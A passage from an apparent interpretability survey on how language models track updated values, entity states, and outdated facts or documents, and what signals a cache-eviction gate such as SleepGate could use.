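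SleepGate also adds a bias to attention scores, so this experiment resembles a soft gate with perfect labels. It suggests that suppressing old values at the question would help if a gate could identify them, but the program supplied the labels, so whether a gate could do so remains untested here. The bias also raised the current value's score, which eviction does only indirectly.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) found much less benefit from correcting attention in a different memory task. It tested 15 models on the N-back task, in which the model reads a sequence of letters and says whether each one matches the letter $N$ places earlier. When a model missed a match, its most important heads had attended elsewhere in only 16% of cases at $N=2$ and 7% at $N=3$. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads raised sensitivity, a measure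 of how well the answers separate matches from non-matches, by a median of 0.05. Weakening the letter identity of all other items throughout the network raised it by 0.60. Removing the same number of random directions had no such effect.

Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. In an overwriting task, the model reports a value, which a head can copy from the right position. An N-back task requires a judgment, and the model can attend to the right letter and still judge wrongly because other letters have influenced its hidden state. This matters for eviction because evicting a token does not remove content that has already spread into other hidden states.

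### No running record of the current state

The experiments so far measured the model after it had read the question. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models work out the current state earlier. Each text describes objects in seven boxes, then describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends by asking what one box contains.

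One set of probes used the final token of the question to predict the location of every object mentioned in the text. Their accuracy stayed below 0.3, where chance is about 0.12. Other probes predicted only whether an object was in the queried box, and their accuracy reached nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. The different number of options does not explain the gap, because the results are still about 0.2 and 0.8 when rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1. The final hidden state mostly encodes information about the queried box.

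This leaves open whether the model updates each box's contents as it processes the text and stores the result at the relevant sentence. Tang and colleagues tested this by probing the box numbers in sentences that describe a change. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of the objects they reported were there. At the end of the question, the figures were 63% and 57%. Earlier states of the box did not appear in earlier layers either. Tang and colleagues conclude that models collect the relevant statements in parallel once the question appears in the input.

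A linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complex form. The probes also used prompts without worked examples, which made the task hard for the models. Without examples, Llama-3.1-70B listed the exact contents of a box in 26% to 56% of cases, depending on the number of changes, compared with 57% to 91% with two worked examples. A model that tracks the boxes more reliably might also keep a better record of their contents.

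Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion by patching. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, a sentence then swaps their contents, and a question asks what Box R contains. In Gemma-2-9B, information about the boxes reached the answer through the swap sentence and the question, while the word "sock" influenced the answer directly from its original position. Patching the final position had a stronger effect than patching the end of the swap sentence. The model apparently leaves the original pairing in place and looks up what was in the other box when the question arrives. Only 38 of the model's 672 heads were enough for an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.34 for random sets of the same size.

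This complicates the aim of evicting outdated information. After the swap, "Box S contains the sock" is false, but the model still gets the answer for Box R from that statement. The swap sentence does not name the objects, so a gate that correctly identified both original statements as outdated and evicted them would delete the only copy of the right answer.

Training can produce hidden states that hold a resolved value before the model reaches the question. Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters to follow chains of assignments. In many of their programs, patching showed the number moving along the chain, from the 8 in `b=8` to the b in `q=b` and then onwards. Those tokens come before the question, so the model had resolved part of the chain in advance. However, the task involved following references, not recognizing outdated values.

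### A tag for removed objects

Tang and colleagues did find one signal that comes close to marking information as outdated. When a text says to remove the jar from Box 2, a probe can read from the hidden states of both "jar" and "2" that the jar is no longer in that box. When they erased the directions used by the probe from the hidden states of "jar" in early layers, the model again named the jar as part of the box's contents. Erasing them at "2" had no such effect, which suggests that the model relied on the information only at the object token.

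The tag that matters belongs to the object, not to the object-box pair, so it suppresses the object everywhere. This caused no errors in the original test texts because each object appeared in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which the tag should fail and tested them. The table shows how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

| Text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
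|---|---|---|
| Removes an object from a box that does not contain it, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
| Removes one of two identical objects, then asks about the other one's box | 56% | 27% |
| Removes an object, puts it into another box, then asks about that box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag corrected 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, which supports the explanation. It corrected only 24% and 50% in the third, where the model also has to account for the order of events.

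A gate could probably read this tag but would have difficulty using it. The tag is on the later mention of the jar, in the sentence that says it was removed, while the entry to evict is the earlier mention. Probes for the accumulated tags performed close to chance at later sentences, so the gate would have to find the tagged word and connect it to the old entry. Errors in the tag could also make the gate evict an object that is still in another box. These sentences state the removal explicitly, whereas an update such as `x=3` contains no word that cancels the 1 and may not produce a tag.

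### Outdated facts and outdated documents

Models' weights also store facts that have changed since training. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked six models 3,511 questions about office holders, coaches, company chairs and owners, and trained a probe to predict which answers had changed since each model's training cutoff. On facts not used to train it, the probe scored a changed fact higher than an unchanged one with probability 0.80 to 0.93, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Methods based on the model's confidence or on whether its answer is correct averaged 0.49 to 0.56.

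These changes were not in the models' training data, so the signal presumably reflects how likely a fact was to change. Part of it comes from how often the fact changed in the past. On facts with at least one earlier change, a simple formula based on that rate reached 0.71, compared with 0.91 for the probe. A creation-time gate has a similar task, since it must score a value before any replacement appears, but the study did not test whether hidden states carry a similar signal for values stated in a prompt.

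Elbadry and colleagues also looked for a direction in the hidden states that influences the answer, by subtracting the average hidden state for correct answers from the average for outdated answers. Removing this direction changed none of Llama-2's answers to 300 questions and fewer than 10% of two other models' answers. Adding a large amount of it lowered the score of the outdated answer by 3.5 in Llama-2. Amplifying a direction can therefore change a model's output even if the model does not normally depend on that direction. The direction they tested was nearly perpendicular to the one the probe reads, so the experiment does not show whether models use the probe's signal.

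Results for outdated documents are weaker. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, gave models documents with advice that had since changed. They used a probe to predict whether a model would give the current or the outdated answer without a document. On the same measure, the probe scored 0.63 for medical questions in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.32 for legal ones, the latter worse than guessing. Pushing hidden states towards the current answer restored at most 2 of 14 medical answers and 1 of 14 legal answers, no better than pushing them in random directions by the same amount.

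Larger models did use information about whether advice was still valid when the text stated it explicitly. Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same old advice and a question dated before or after the advice expired. With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B gave the old answer only 12 percentage points more often when the advice was still valid than when it had expired. When the text also stated the advice's expiry date, the difference was 100 points.

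In Qwen2.5-72B, copying the hidden states of the question date from a prompt in which the advice was valid into one in which it had expired moved the answer scores by 23.1. A patch at the document's own date moved them by 0.04. At the first layer, such a patch is much like editing the date in the prompt, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how the model judges validity. It is more informative that the effect reached the position where the answer begins only in later layers, with 80% of it present by layer 63 of 80. The model compared the dates while preparing its answer, and the old document carried no mark of its own that it had expired. The heads involved in the comparison also helped with ordinary numerical comparisons.

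### What a gate could read

None of these models had a gate, so any conclusion about gates is an inference. If a transformer determines which value is current only when the question arrives, the hidden states may not contain a ready-made signal for a gate that scores entries earlier. The gate would have to compare entries itself, as SleepGate does when it sets its flag, and an attribution study would then describe that comparison rather than the transformer.

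A gate that evicts only after the question arrives could use a strong signal, but the model would have to keep the full cache until then. Delaying eviction would still help with long answers, where the cache continues to grow, but would help little when the prompt itself is too long to store.

Intervening right after an update may also be too early. In Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues examined 121 failures by asking the question at different points of a dialogue. In 39 cases the model already favored the old value just after the update, and in the other 82 it did so only after later text. Copying the update's attention key from a successful run corrected 93% of failures when the question followed immediately, but only 9% when the rest of the dialogue came first, including another mention of the old value. A gate that evicted the original entry would have the same problem, because the later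 mention creates a new entry that requires a separate eviction decision.

Qwen's error is partly caused by entries stored in the cache before the question arrives. The main evidence for this comes from Guo and colleagues, who patched failed runs with keys from successful runs on the renamed texts from the previous section, in which `x=1; x=3` becomes, for example, `q=1; x=3`. Replacing the keys of the old assignments recovered 49.2% of the score gap.

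However, those keys cannot mark an entry as superseded, because the model computed them before the final update. The replacement changed which variable they appeared to belong to. The result shows that old entries compete because their keys match the variable in the question. A gate can use the same match to find entries about one variable, as SleepGate does with its signatures. Oh and Demberg similarly found that in Llama models, the information linking a box to its object was mainly in the keys. A gate would still have to determine which matching entry is newer and whether it changes the value.

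The same experiment also suggests that the update itself may carry a signal. Replacing the key of the current assignment with the one from the renamed text moved the score gap by −21.3%, further towards the old value. The final assignment was identical in both texts, so its key must have depended on whether earlier text had assigned the same variable. In the original text, this dependence helped the current value. The key of `x=3` may therefore encode that the assignment replaces an earlier one, and a gate could use this even when it first scores the entry. The effect could also arise because the copied key did not fit the rest of the run, and Guo and colleagues did not test whether the key encodes a replacement.

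A probe could test for a signal that a variable has been reassigned by reading the hidden state of the 3 in `x=1; x=3` and in `y=1; x=3`, with many different names and values. To succeed on new names, the probe would have to detect that the assignment repeats an earlier variable. Adding texts in which the variable keeps its value, such as `x=3; x=3`, would show whether the signal means a changed value or only a repeated name. Patching could then establish whether the model uses the signal. The same probe would be worth training on a transformer trained jointly with a gate, which could have learned to write a signal that ordinary models lack.
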